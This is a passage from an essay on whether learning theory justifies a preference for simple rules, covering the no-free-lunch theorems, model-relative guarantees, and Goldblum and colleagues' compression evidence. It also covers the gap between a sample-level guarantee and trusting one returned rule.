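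Some philosophers doubt that even the classical theory is about simplicity. Harman and Kulkarni, whose 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning* drew some philosophers to the theory, speak only of trading fit against "something else". Sterkenburg reports that their reason is the one-parameter class of sine waves. If sine waves count as simple, ranking classes by VC dimension doesn't rank them by simplicity. In 2009 Harman and Kulkarni wrote that they preferred to see VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity.

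Sterkenburg replies to Harman and Kulkarni, as he does to Domingos, that low capacity is itself a kind of simplicity. But if Harman and Kulkarni are right, the classical theory never supported Occam's razor, so the new accounts can't use it to justify the razor.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to support the view that no preference among rules can be justified. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days.

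Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history and three mistakes in another. It makes one mistake in three of the remaining histories and two mistakes in the other three. Averaged over all eight histories, every method is wrong half the time, including a method that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

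The same holds for rules on 10-bit strings. Learner A gets half of the strings outside the sample wrong, averaged over every way of labelling them, and so does any other learner, however it breaks ties. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, cross-validation is no more justified than anti-cross-validation, which picks the rule that does worst on held-out examples.

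Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to averaging over all labellings as if they were equally likely, because this assumes that the labels we have seen carry no information about the others. Nothing can be learned under that assumption, so it's no surprise that all methods do equally badly. Wolpert answered that anyone who favours an algorithm must justify a different distribution over sources. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has given no good reason for the uniform distribution, or for assuming that a distribution over sources exists at all.

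They still accept a weaker result that doesn't depend on averaging. Every learner that uses only data does badly on some source where another learner does well. For example, Learner A fails on a coin-toss table, but a learner that always returns that table succeeds.

This rules out an absolute justification for either kind of simplicity, meaning one that holds for every source. A designer who restricts the class to the twelve one-symbol formulas will fail on most sources. A learner that picks the simplest perfect fit will also fail on some sources, as Domingos objected.

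### Justification relative to assumptions

A weaker justification is still possible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take both data and an explicit assumption as input. ERM is undefined without a hypothesis class, as is Bayesian learning without a prior. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever assumption it is given.

Given any class of low capacity and enough data, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) will probably return a rule close to the best in that class. A method that maximised training error has no such guarantee, although both methods fail on some data sources. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this guarantee a model-relative justification for ERM, where "model" means the class or prior.

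They connect this to David Hume's argument about induction. Hume held that all reasoning from past to future assumes that nature is uniform, that logic can't prove this uniformity, and that any argument for it from experience is circular. Following the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, they answer that each induction needs some assumption, usually a local one about its subject, but that no single assumption underlies them all. They admit that this doesn't fully defeat the sceptic, who can still ask what supports each local assumption.

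Ex ante simplicity fits this scheme well. The designer supplies a small class, and the fundamental theorem gives a guarantee relative to that class. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the new razor has no comparable general guarantee, because the explanation depends on one particular preference being good.

That contrast weakens if we treat the architecture, the starting distribution and the units as the designer's assumption. The guess-and-check learner then has a relative guarantee, because the number of examples it needs depends on how often random draws produce the source's rule, whatever that rule looks like. A similar guarantee for gradient descent would require knowing which rules a given architecture and starting point make more likely, and researchers can work this out exactly only in simple cases such as linear regression.

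### Do real data share the preference?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) defend the assumption itself in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Their evidence is the basis for Wilson's claim that real data and neural networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity.

They argue first that almost all the labellings in a uniform average have no pattern. The chance that a random string of n bits has a description at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k). For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the chance of saving at least 100 bits is less than 2 in 10^30.

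They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If labels are random, any classifier with a short description does little better than guessing, even on the data it was chosen to fit. For 50,000 random labels in ten classes, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can't have an average loss below about 2.16 nats (ignoring small constants), compared with 2.30 for guessing.

Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. A trained network assigns probabilities to labels, and a standard code can use those probabilities to store the labels in fewer bits. Goldblum and colleagues added the sizes of the compressed network and the decoding program to the size of the encoded labels. For most of the tables they tried, and for two sets of photographs, the total was still well below the size of the plain list of labels.

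"The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in ..." tests whether neural networks' preference for simplicity is general. It reports training convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, converted into images. Although neighbouring pixels in these images had no spatial relationship, compression bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance on new examples. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short expressions generate. Language models with random, untrained weights also gave simple sequences higher probability.

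These results make it very unlikely that real labels resemble coin tosses. They give weaker support to the claim that networks are biased toward the right kind of simplicity, because highly compressible data can still follow a pattern that a given network is poorly suited to learn. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, for example, ReLU networks failed to learn some short rules about remainders. The choice of datasets may also make the bias look more helpful than it is. Sterkenburg cites a suggestion by Duda, Hart and Stork that people tend to ignore problems on which Occam's razor fails.

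Sterkenburg and colleagues treat the appeal to structure in real data as the kind of assumption that needs defending. Experiments can support such an assumption, and those by Goldblum and colleagues support it for several kinds of data. But the assumption would then be an empirical claim about those data, whereas the classical norms hold for any source of data.

### Simple worlds, simple data and local facts

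Sterkenburg and colleagues sketch several ways to defend the assumption but endorse none. The boldest is to claim that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning that we can't justify further, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general claim hard to believe. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but that success is what needs to be explained.

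People may also make data simple by the way they collect, sort and label them. Standardised collection may leave patterns that a fast learner with a preference for simple rules can find. Nobody adds these patterns by hand, since an image classifier receives only raw pixel values. The idea that people simplify the data is less plausible for internet text, which developers mostly take as they find it.

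A more modest defence relies on facts about each domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025) argue that photographs have distinctive statistical regularities, such as power-law scaling, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat, because it replaces a general principle with a separate study of each domain. It's also unclear whether the regularities amount to simplicity.

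The evidence so far fits the local approach best. In experiments by Teney and colleagues, the benefit of ReLUs varied a lot with the task, which a general preference for simple rules wouldn't explain.

Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view of science as a whole in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* In their example, if most untested drugs do nothing, it's sensible to start by assuming that a new drug does nothing either. But aspirin is known to affect the body, so it may be more sensible to expect it to have several side effects, even though that assumption is less simple.

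They also separate two senses of parsimony that scientists often treat as one. A theory can be parsimonious because it is compatible with few possible observations, which is close to low capacity, or because it has few components, such as causes or mechanisms. Quantum electrodynamics has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only in the first sense.

Dubova and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether to judge parsimony before or after fitting the data, or whether to judge a whole class or one fitted member of it. In their illustration of double descent, polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well on data from a cubic curve, while one of degree 20 does badly. The choice matters here because the polynomials of degree 1,000 are the least parsimonious of the three classes before fitting, yet fitting still produces a smooth curve. They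 conclude that parsimony is not a universal guide and that scientists need complex theories as well as simple ones.

### From the guarantee to the rule in hand

Even where a guarantee exists, it concerns the method before anyone draws a sample. Suppose ERM searches the twelve one-symbol formulas and returns "first bit", which fits all 200 examples. The counting bound gives a probability of at least 95%, over the draw of the sample, that every formula fitting the whole sample has a true risk of at most 2.7%. It doesn't follow that "first bit", once returned, has a 95% chance of having a risk that low.

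That doesn't follow. The 95% is a probability over the samples that the source might have produced. The true risk of "first bit" is a fixed number, so a probability for it would have to express someone's degree of belief, which the theorem doesn't provide. Sterkenburg mentions two arguments that could justify the inference.

In the Fisherian argument, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, either "first bit" has a true risk of at most 2.7%, or the sample was of an exceptional kind that turns up less than 5% of the time. If it's reasonable to dismiss the second possibility, we can conclude that the rule is good.

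The behavioural argument, associated with Jerzy Neyman, is for a policy of relying on every formula that fits the whole sample, not for any claim about this particular rule. Over many problems, the policy will lead to error at most 5% of the time, which is a reason to follow it now.

Both arguments can mislead if good rules are rare. Imagine 100,000 separate learning problems. In ten of them, the source labels strings by their first bit. In the rest, it does the same but reverses the label of every string beginning with five 1s, which gives "first bit" a true risk of 3.1%. In each of the remaining problems, the chance that 200 examples include no such string is about 0.17%, so "first bit" will fit all 200 examples in about 175 of them.

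The guarantee holds easily, since it fails in far fewer than 5% of the 100,000 problems. But "first bit" fits perfectly in about 185 of them, and in about 175 of those its true risk is above the limit. Someone who reasoned in Fisher's way after each perfect fit would be wrong about 95% of the time, because the behavioural policy limits the error rate across all the problems, not among the ones in which we would rely on the rule.

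To trust the rule we have, we also need some idea of how often such rules are right in problems like this one. That is again an assumption about the source, and we need the same kind of assumption to trust a trained network on the basis of a compression bound. Sterkenburg leaves the matter open and accepts that guarantees of this kind provide some justification.

In practice, engineers usually test the returned rule on fresh examples. In the imaginary series, a rule with a true risk of 3.1% would pass 1,000 fresh examples without a mistake about twice in 100 trillion attempts, so almost certainly none of the 175 bad cases would pass. Sterkenburg points out that the guarantee for such a test is still a statement about frequencies, and so needs the same kind of bridge, but the difference would matter only if good rules were extraordinarily rare. The test works just as well for a memorised table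 as for a one-symbol formula.
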